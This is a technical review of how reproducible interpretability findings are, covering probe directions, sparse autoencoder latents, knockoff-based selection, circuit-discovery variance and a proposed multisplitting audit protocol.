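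Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them in all 36 ways around identical task text, in ten models from four families. Directions from the same pair of framings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. A bootstrap over tasks would have made the directions look almost perfectly stable, although another researcher's wording would have produced very different ones.

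The scores changed with the wording too. Each score was the largest distance, at any layer, between the probe's AUC and 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen test prompt a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. Noël correlated the scores with model size in four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs of framings and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about its sign, and choosing different framings reproduced both results.

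Correlations over four models are usually noisy, but these did not come only from noise in the scored prompts. Noël recomputed the trends on separate halves of those prompts, and each pair of framings gave much the same trend in both halves. Two other series, one with six models and one with four, also produced both positive and negative trends.

Differences between the four models explained only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël summarised this with a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1, with 0.80 as the conventional target. The coefficient was 0.018 for a single pair of framings. Scoring unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while using unlimited framings would raise it to 0.54. These values are uncertain with so few models, and the coefficient reached 0.263 in one of the series. In all three series, though, models responded differently to different framings,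 and adding test prompts cannot correct for that.

### Control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how well a probe scores when its labels have no meaning. The researcher assigns random labels, trains and scores the probe on them, and subtracts this score from the probe's score on the real labels. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. A flexible probe that memorises its training data may score well on both tasks, in which case its selectivity is low.

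Control scores from many random relabellings can also serve as the reference distribution for a significance test. If 4 of 199 relabellings score at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.025. The researcher must repeat every selection step for each relabelling, including the choice of the best layer. A probe with chance accuracy gets at least 12 of 16 balanced test examples right 3.8% of the time. If a researcher picks the best of 16 such probes, one from each layer, the chance of scoring at least 12 rises to 47% if the layers are independent. Real layers are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but rerunning the whole search on shuffled labels accounts for both the selection and the correlation.

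Noël adapted the control to directions that other researchers had published. The original direction averaged the differences within 204 pairs of prompts, and the control flipped the sign of each difference at random. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, the average control score was between 70% and 116% of the published one. The original direction beat the control by at least two standard deviations in one model with one format, and in two other models with the other format.

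A probe can pass a control task by using superficial cues. In the prompts that Noël scored, a classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993. Many of the test prompts were multiple-choice questions and could be identified by words such as "choice". The random labels in a control task have no connection to these words either, so the control cannot distinguish a probe that detects multiple-choice format from one that detects evaluation awareness.

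Testing the probe on data from another source can reveal this kind of dependence. Cho, Wu and colleagues (*The Confidence Manifold*, 2026) trained probes to recognise correct answers in 11 language models. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.97 on new questions from the same data set, but between 0.39 and 0.66 on other data sets, which is close to guessing. Training on several data sets together raised it to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

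Probe accuracy can replicate even when researchers retrain the language model itself. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs for each of five model sizes. Probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, had similar scores across runs, although the models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately. Each run learns its own coordinates for the activations, so similar scores do not mean the probe weights agree.

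### Sparse probes

A sparse probe uses only a few neurons or SAE latents, which researchers then report as the explanation. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) compares each latent's average activation in two classes of text and keeps the 16 to 256 latents with the largest differences. It then fits a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, whose weight is chosen by cross-validation, and ranks the latents by coefficient size.

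This is a lasso selection for a yes-or-no outcome, so correlated latents, weak effects and cross-validation can all change the list. But a sparse probe on latents has another source of instability, because the candidates come from a trained dictionary. Unlike the genes in a genetic study, which stay the same when the lasso is rerun, the candidate latents change when a researcher retrains the SAE.

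### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares pairs of SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only the random starting weights varied. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which is its contribution to the reconstructed activations. Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a latent as shared if both methods matched it to the same latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

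Dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while dictionaries of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Larger dictionaries generally overlapped less. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the latent would activate. A clear description is therefore not evidence that another training run would find the same latent.

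Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they checked how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a similar decoder vector. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because their matching rule ignored the encoder vectors. About half of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

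The type of SAE made a large difference. The table compares four types with similar numbers of active latents. Explained variance measures how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations.

| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with lasso-type penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
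| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the dictionaries that reconstructed the activations best were the least reproducible. More training improved reproducibility only up to a point. For TopK, the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%, even after training on 10 billion tokens.

How much this instability affects a sparse probe depends on which latents the probe selects. If it selects five latents and each independently has a 0.75 probability of reappearing in another dictionary, all five reappear only 24% of the time. With a probability of 0.42, all five reappear 1.3% of the time. The most important latents may reappear more often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. Removing unstable latents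 did far less damage than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents.

In each run, the unstable latents mostly lie in a limited region of the activation space, and this region is similar from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the SAE can describe a plane equally well with many different sets of directions. As with groups of correlated variables, a claim about the region can be reproducible even when a claim about one latent is not.

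The control was a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. SAEs trained on it had few stable latents, but automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly.

### How knockoffs work

Knockoffs are a method for limiting the FDR when a researcher tests many latents for a link to some property. *Derandomized knockoffs* (Ren and Barber, 2022) describes how the analyst generates an artificial copy of every candidate variable without looking at the outcome. Exchanging any variable with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all variables and copies unchanged.

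The analyst then fits a lasso with all the variables and copies as candidates and computes

Wⱼ = |coefficient of variable j| − |coefficient of its copy|

If variable j adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other variables provide, the lasso has no basis for favoring it over its copy, so Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. A variable that does add information tends to have a large positive Wⱼ.

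This symmetry gives an estimate of the number of false discoveries. If four statistics are below −0.2, roughly four null variables probably lie above 0.2. The method selects every variable with Wⱼ ≥ T, where T is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number of statistics at or below −T) / (number at or above T) ≤ q

and q is the target FDR. At q = 0.1, it therefore selects at least ten variables or none.

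### A knockoff study of sentiment latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied this method to a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. It kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation on 4,096 film-review sentences and tested which ones helped tell positive reviews from negative ones. At a target FDR of 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. The threshold rule implies that at most 11 statistics were at or below −0.158.

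Addressing multiple testing is better than picking latents that look convincing, but several of the study's conclusions do not follow from its results. The FDR is an average, so the share of false positives in any one list can exceed 10%, yet Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives".

The study used one random set of knockoff copies and one seed. Anyone with the code can reproduce the 129 latents exactly, but a new set of copies could produce a different list. Ren and Barber note that knockoff results can vary greatly between runs on the same data.

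The guarantee also depends on the quality of the copies. Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents followed a normal distribution. SAE latents are often exactly zero, and one of the ten highest-ranked latents was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. A copy with normal noise is almost never exactly zero and can be negative, so it is easy to tell from the original. The statistics of null latents may then not be symmetric around zero. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in the abstract but claims elsewhere in the paper that the guarantee doesn't require normality. It is unknown how far the true FDR is from 10%.

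Enkhbayar concludes that the 75% of latents the method did not select "represent noise or spurious correlations". A latent can also miss the threshold because its effect is weak, the sample is too small, or it is redundant. If two near-duplicate latents both track sentiment closely, neither adds much information beyond the other, and the method may select neither.

The study's counts suggest that some of the unselected latents carry information. Of the statistics between −0.158 and 0.158, 203 were positive and at least 169 were zero or negative. If the null statistics are symmetric, the excess of up to 34 positive statistics suggests perhaps a few dozen undetected latents, although chance could explain much of it. Most unselected latents could still add nothing, but we cannot tell which ones from these counts.

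The study also presents the gap between selected and unselected latents as validation. Their averages differed by 1.79 standard deviations, but any rule that selects the largest values creates such a gap. Separating the top quarter of normally distributed noise from the rest gives a difference of 2.7 standard deviations by the same formula.

The statistic for a null latent is negative half of the time, and the method uses such negative values to estimate the number of false discoveries. Enkhbayar interprets the most negative statistics, which ranged down to −0.445, as latents that are "actively misleading for the task", but the results do not distinguish a misleading latent from an ordinary null latent whose copy happened to receive a larger coefficient.

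The study reports a classification accuracy of 77.4%, measured on the sentences used to fit the classifier. Accuracy on new sentences would be better evidence that the selection is useful.

### Averaging over many sets of copies

Derandomised knockoffs address the dependence on a single set of copies much as multisplitting addresses the dependence on a single split. Ren, Wei and Candès (2020), in *Derandomizing Knockoffs*, run the method many times with new copies and keep the variables selected in more than a set fraction of the runs. They prove a limit on the expected number of false discoveries. They also applied the method to genetic data on prostate cancer and found that other studies had replicated the associations it reported.

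Ren and Barber's version limits the FDR. In each run, a selected variable receives the value

p / (1 + number of statistics at or below −T)

where p is the number of candidates, and an unselected variable receives zero. The analyst averages each variable's values over all runs and finds the largest k for which at least k variables have an average of p/(qk) or more. Those variables form the final selection.

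The proof uses the fact that, in each run, the expected values of the null variables add up to at most p. Averaging preserves this limit however strongly the runs depend on each other. In Ren and Barber's experiments, the averaged method had similar power to a single run, and its selections varied much less.

The averaged method can still lose power. Suppose a run on the 512 sentiment latents selects 129 of them and has 11 statistics at or below −T. Each selected latent gets 512/12 = 42.7, just above the required 512/(0.1 × 129) = 39.7. If the same 129 latents were selected in only 80% of many such runs, their averages would be 34.1, and the method would select none of them. Ren and Barber therefore allow a stricter target within each run. If runs at a 5% target selected 100 latents and had four statistics at or below −T, latents selected in 80% of the runs would average 81.9, well above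 the required 51.2. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) identifies this loss from averaging as a limitation of the method and adds that correlated variables can severely affect its power.

Averaging would make Enkhbayar's list more reproducible, but it would not correct the normal approximation. It would also leave the dictionary and the sentences unchanged, so it could not show whether the list is replicable.

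### Testing latents on held-out data

Data splitting does not require artificial copies. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) ranked the latents of a particle physics model by their association with a known concept on one set of events, then measured the association again on a separate set. It compared each candidate with latents that activate about as often. For sparse probes, it chose the latents on the first set, then refitted the probe and scored it on held-out events.

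*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of 1,200 text sequences to train the SAE, 20% to score the latents and 20% to test the effects of intervening on them. A search for selective latents can favour rare events. In the first attempt, the twelve latents that appeared most selective responded to words that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few to test. The study then required each candidate concept to occur at least 60 times in the 20% used for scoring.

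As in ordinary data splitting, such a test is valid for the latents that one particular split produced, and here those latents also depend on one particular dictionary. The description of a latent needs its own test. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) use SAEs to find what predicts an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. They select latents that predict the outcome, and a language model then describes each one in words, for example as "mentions being surprised or shocked". *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) notes that the selection step can use the lasso. A significant held-out association between this latent and clicks does not establish that surprise predicts clicks, because the latent may also respond to texts that don't mention surprise. Testing that claim requires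 new headlines labelled for surprise.

A held-out association is also weak evidence of what happens when a researcher changes the latent. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of interventions on 1,755 others. In one example, which they chose after the main analysis, the model completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

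Guo and colleagues prove that associations across natural prompts generally cannot determine the effects of an intervention, because an intervention can create combinations of activations that don't occur in those prompts. Among latents whose removal had any effect, predictions from a probe had the correct sign in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations.

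Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* tests intervention effects directly by comparing the model's behaviour with and without each latent. The method accumulates the evidence as an e-value and limits the FDR across the dictionary with the same selection rule that Ren and Barber use. The researcher can check the results early and stop after any number of comparisons without raising the error rate.

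## Circuits: the best-measured case of unstable explanations

Circuits have the best-documented instability of all the explanations that researchers select from inside a network. Several teams have repeated the search for a circuit with new prompts, wording and settings, and have often selected different parts of the same network.

### How circuit discovery works

Most language models consist of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process it at each word. Circuit researchers treat these components as the nodes of a graph and the connections between them as its edges. GPT-2 small, an early model that many circuit studies use, has 144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and 32,491 edges.

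A standard task is indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". For each such prompt, researchers write a corrupted version that removes the clue, for example by replacing the second "Tom" with another name. They then look for the circuit in three steps:

1. **Score.** They run the model on the original prompt but give one edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt. The edge's score is the resulting change in the output, such as the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom".
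2. **Average.** They average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
3. **Select.** They keep the edges with the largest averages.

To test the circuit, researchers run the model with its edges intact and all other edges set to their corrupted values. The circuit is faithful if the model still behaves much as before.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats this procedure as statistical estimation followed by selection. Each edge has an unknown average score over all possible prompts for the task, which researchers estimate from a sample of them.

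Exact scoring takes two runs of the model for every edge and prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small with 1,000 prompts. Most researchers therefore approximate the scores from the model's gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies an edge's gradient by the change in its activation. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradients at several points between the corrupted and the original input. Another common method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

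### How the cut-off amplifies small changes

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was typically about half its mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts therefore leaves a standard error of about 5% of the mean for exact scores and often more than 10% for EAP scores. This uncertainty would matter little if only the scores were reported, but the last step turns them into a list of edges.

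Suppose a circuit is limited to 20 edges. Ten edges score far above the rest, and another 40 are nearly tied for the remaining ten places. Two runs will share the top ten edges and, on average, only 2.5 of the others. That is about 12.5 shared edges out of 27.5 distinct edges across both runs, a Jaccard index of 0.45, even if no score changed by more than a few per cent.

ACDC also amplifies small changes because each removal affects later ones. If two connections carry the same information, removing the first makes the second necessary. The lasso does something similar with near-duplicate variables.

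### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues studied three tasks: indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For each combination of task and model, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and reran the whole search with EAP-IG on each sample. The mean Jaccard index was 0.561.

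The table gives the mean index for each combination, followed by the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | not reported | 0.42 / 21% | 0.33 / 21% |
| Indirect object | 0.67 / 11% | 0.39 / 66% | 0.34 / 69% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 / 8% | 0.66 / 80% | 0.69 / 75% |

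The perfect score comes from a circuit with a single edge, and without that circuit the mean falls to 0.50. For two of the tasks, the Llama circuits differed from the full model on most prompts, so they would be poor explanations even if every resample had produced the same circuits.

The index was higher when the researchers generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). They suggest that the mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. But two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size, so resampling alone cannot easily explain the gap. The circuit error for Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task also fell, from 66% under the bootstrap to 15% with new datasets. Some other difference between the experiments, perhaps the number of prompts, probably contributed to these results.

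Changing the settings could replace nearly the whole circuit. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how the software averaged the scores and which values it gave to disabled edges produced a greater-than circuit that shared three of 35 edges with the median circuit, an overlap of 0.086. On the indirect-object task, a different way of approximating the scores gave an overlap of 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14.

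The team also varied several settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the searches concentrated on a small part of the network. But 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and just four appeared in more than 80%.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two 20-edge circuits must share at least 18 edges to reach that threshold. In their own bootstrap experiments, only the one-edge circuit reached it.

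Searches for other circuits agree more closely. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that process whether a noun refers to something living. In each of four models, three searches with different prompts found circuits with overlaps between 0.8 and 1.0. Circuits made of random edges did not restore the behaviour, so the result is not an artefact of an easy test. Three searches are far fewer than 100, but they show that overlap can be high.

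High overlap can also be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers. The models used mostly the same components for different inputs to a task, but most of each circuit also appeared in the circuits for other tasks. A circuit can therefore be stable mainly because it contains components that the model uses for almost everything.

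### Which kinds of variation a better method can remove

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish variation from resampling the prompts, variation from rephrasing them, and variation in how well one circuit fits individual prompts.

Wu and colleagues reduce the first kind with a new scoring method, CEAP. Suppose the input changes from the corrupted to the original prompt in two equal steps. An edge's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first step and then stays there. The output changes by 2 per unit of activation in the first step and doesn't respond to the activation in the second, so the edge contributes 2 in total. EAP-IG averages the rates of 2 and 0 and multiplies by the total change in activation, which gives 1. CEAP multiplies each rate by the change in activation in that step, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. Wu and colleagues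 prove that CEAP ranks edges by their true effect whenever the effects are additive, and that EAP-IG can rank them wrongly.

The comparison covered four models and three tasks, with four subsamples of 1,000 prompts from each dataset of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. Part of the instability in earlier results therefore came from the approximation rather than the model.

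Rephrasing is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also differed between templates in the other tasks.

If the model handles two templates differently, the average circuit depends on how many prompts of each the researcher includes. Suppose edge A has a score of 1 on the first template and 0 on the second, while edge B has the opposite scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, a dataset with 60% of its prompts from the first template selects A, and one with 40% selects B. Adding more prompts in the same proportions makes both averages more precise, but the two datasets still select different edges. Wu and colleagues conclude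 that a single circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. In models trained to have few nonzero weights, circuits overlapped more between templates but also more between different tasks, so this training did not clearly solve the problem.

This seems to conflict with the overlap of about 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. But they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, and they averaged the scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

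The third kind of variation concerns the measure of faithfulness, not the choice of edges. Wu and colleagues compute unfaithfulness as

|1 − (effect in the circuit) / (effect in the full model)|

where the effect is the change in the output between the corrupted and the original prompt. If the full model's effect is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.60, unfaithfulness is 0.25. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.06, it is 5, although the gap is only a quarter as large. On one prompt it reached about 20, while most prompts from the same template had low values. Wu and colleagues found that such extreme values typically came from prompts on which the full model's own effect was close to zero, and they call this variation largely benign.

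### Changing the analyst's choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how far a circuit depends on choices that competent analysts could make differently. The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. It crossed seven choices:

- the scoring method,
- the values given to disabled edges,
- the type of corrupted prompt,
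- the measure of the circuit's quality,
- the threshold on that measure,
- the wording of the prompts,
- the random seed that picks the prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so the results come from the other 7,561. One of the four quality measures accounts for 52% of these usable specifications, because specifications that used it almost always produced a circuit.

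The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and about 1% of pairs had a Jaccard index above 0.8. The mean index was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level for circuits of the median size (200 edges).

Mahale then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement, modelled on the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The main version of the statement gives the part of the network where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of specifications. The most common statement, produced by 41% of specifications, was that the circuit was distributed and mostly in the early layers. The next most common, produced by 28%, was that it was sparse and mostly in the late layers.

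Under Mahale's proposed filability criterion, an analyst may file such a statement at tolerance α only if at least a share 1 − α of the specifications lead to it. The loosest tolerance in the study was 20%, which requires a share of 80%, and 41% is far below that. Even if exactly 80% of specifications agreed, two chosen at random would give different statements in 32% to 36% of cases. The share depends on which specifications the analyst lists and how many survive, since each one counts equally.

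Standardising a single choice did not solve the problem. The quality measure mattered most, but fixing it still left different statements in 59.4% of pairs. Fixing the random seed barely changed the result, but the choice of prompts may still matter, because the other six choices still varied and could hide its effect.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale removed the size class from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the rate of disagreement fell from 73.2% to 27.1%. This average combines two very different situations. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges all led to the same statement, while pairs of ten-edge circuits disagreed about 45% of the time. (The figures by size keep the size class in the statement, but this makes little difference once size is fixed.)

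Comparing circuits of equal size also reversed the result against random circuits. Across all sizes, statements from discovered circuits disagreed with each other more often than those from random circuits (73.2% against 67.7%). But a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every component of the network, so all such circuits lead to the same statement. At equal size, statements from discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contain information about the model.

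Circuits found under different specifications may differ and still each be correct, because each specification defines a different effect to measure. An edge can matter when the corrupted prompt changes one name and not when it changes another, just as the coefficient for a house's number of rooms depends on whether floor area is in the model. But a single circuit doesn't support a claim about the system's general logic that leaves out the specification.

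The results cover one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of unrelated words, then part of the sequence again, and must predict the next word. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

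In the largest model, the mean Jaccard index was 0.37 for circuits from different word-frequency bands and only 0.39 for circuits from the same band, so most of the difference between circuits came from drawing new prompts, not from word frequency. In the smallest model, the index was 0.76 for different bands and 0.80 for the same band.

The circuits nevertheless performed similarly. Within a band, a circuit from one draw was about as accurate on another draw's prompts as on its own. The researchers then took the edges common to all five conditions and added those selected for only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on that band. If rare words needed a separate mechanism, the edges in that mechanism should have helped mainly with rare words.

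In every model but the smallest, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, since the edges that qualified in the largest model recovered only 14% of the accuracy. If the model has several routes for the same information, each search may keep a different one, so that none appears in all five conditions.

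To check that their test could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results similar to those for copying.

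The circuits were not fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, but those from the two more common bands were 72% accurate on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The result also depends on a strict test that keeps only the selected edges. Many studies use a looser test that keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, which can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. The looser test raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

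Mahale tested whether the same explanation could account for the unstable statements and concluded that it could not. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance, was only 0.015. By comparison, the circuits of Makou and colleagues agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in all but the smallest model.

These figures conflict less than they seem to. If two circuits are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples. In the four larger models, the copying circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%, so unrelated errors would produce about 79% to 92% agreement. The observed agreement is therefore no evidence that these circuits make the same errors. The transfer tests are much better evidence of a common mechanism.

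Two circuits that rely on the same main mechanism can also have a kappa near zero. They may share the edges that contribute most to performance but lack different minor ones, and so fail on different borderline prompts. Some of Mahale's circuits also barely performed the task. At the smallest sizes, accuracy was about 51%, which is roughly chance if the test is a choice between two names, so these circuits can't be used to show that the model has a second working mechanism. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where accuracy reached 95%, but a transfer test among these accurate circuits would be more informative.

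Unstable edges are a problem for anyone who reports particular edges as the mechanism, but they matter little if the goal is only to change a model's behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits of SAE latents and combines the latents' directions into vectors that change behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, two draws of examples gave circuits with edge overlaps of 0.77 for one behaviour and 0.58 for another. The vectors from the two draws had average cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and changed the behaviour by similar amounts. The vectors average over many latents, so replacing some edges has little effect.

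### Sampling noise and non-identifiability

More prompts can resolve some disagreements between circuits. Suppose there is only one remaining place in a circuit for two edges with true average scores of 0.11 and 0.10, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. The weaker edge gets the higher average score about 16% of the time with 100 prompts, but less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000.

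Suppose that a model has two routes for the same information, and that its output stays the same as long as one of them works. Disabling either route alone changes nothing, so both score zero on every prompt. A circuit with either route reproduces the behaviour perfectly. The criteria therefore do not single out one circuit, even with unlimited prompts, a problem called non-identifiability.

Méloux and colleagues note that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, since small samples and approximate scores also cause instability. Searches for alternative circuits give more direct evidence. Makou and colleagues describe earlier work that enumerated the possible explanations of small networks trained on logical functions and found many circuits that reproduced a network without error. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for several circuits for the same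 language-model task, penalising overlap between them, and found structurally distinct circuits that were each faithful, sparse and complete.

A circuit can also be non-identifiable when the results look stable. If ACDC always tests the two routes in the same order, it removes the first and keeps the second in every run. All the circuits are identical and pass the 0.8 threshold, although a circuit with the other route would explain the behaviour equally well.

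## Designing a replicability audit from multisplitting

Overlap between circuits measures how consistently a search selects the same components, but it does not show that those components matter. An audit therefore also has to test them on data not used to find them, and multisplitting provides both kinds of evidence.

The following protocol adapts multisplitting to attributions, probes, latents and circuits, and adds safeguards from recent interpretability studies. It is not an established procedure and has not been tested as a whole.

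1. Write down the claim, its null hypothesis and the smallest effect worth reporting.
2. Choose the independent unit, such as a prompt template or a topic, and divide the data by that unit.
3. In each split, rerun the whole selection on one half of the units.
4. Test the selected components on the other half.
5. Combine each component's p-values with a quantile γ fixed beforehand.
6. Report selection frequencies, effect sizes, and the overlap between selected sets compared with chance for sets of that size.
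7. Repeat the selection and the test on fresh data.

### The claim and its null hypothesis

The claim "This latent represents sentiment" is too vague to test. A testable version is that switching the latent off lowers the probability of a positive completion by at least two percentage points, on average over templates for film reviews. The null hypothesis is that the average drop is less than two points. The threshold is above zero because most components probably have some tiny effect, and with enough prompts, a test against exactly zero would reject for nearly all of them.

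A claim about switching off one latent has an advantage over a claim about its coefficient in a sparse probe, because the effect of switching it off in an otherwise intact model is the same quantity in every split. The combined p-value is therefore valid without screening. The probe coefficient is a submodel coefficient, so its meaning can change between splits.

The claim also rests on assumptions, such as which value replaces the latent's activation when a researcher switches the latent off. *Position* (2026), which audited ten interpretability papers, argues that researchers must disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. An auditor should record these assumptions before running any splits.

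### Splitting by template

Prompts from the same template are not independent. Suppose a researcher writes 25 prompts from each of eight templates, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect is 0.1 between templates and 0.1 between prompts within a template. Treating the 200 prompts as independent gives a standard error of about 0.01 for the average effect. The true standard error is 0.036, because the variation between templates is averaged over only eight of them. A 95% interval based on the smaller figure would contain the average over all such templates only about 40% of the time.

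Dividing the prompts at random hides this problem, because both halves contain all eight templates. An edge that matters only for those templates can pass selection on one half and the test on the other. Wu and colleagues found nearly disjoint circuits for different groups of templates, so this is a practical concern. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) gives similar evidence for probes. Its linear decoder allowed for the variation between training templates, but did worse on new templates than that variation predicted, because the new templates moved the activations in directions that the training templates had not.

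Splitting by template requires many templates. Splitting eight in half leaves only four for testing. Even if the effect exceeds the minimum in all four, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. If each split selects ten components and γ is 0.5, a component passes at the 5% level only if its uncorrected p-value is at most 0.05 × 0.5/10 = 0.0025 in at least half of the splits. The sign test needs at least nine held-out templates to give a p-value that low, and with nine, the effect must exceed the minimum in every one. The audit would therefore need at least 18 templates, and more if the effect falls short in some of them.

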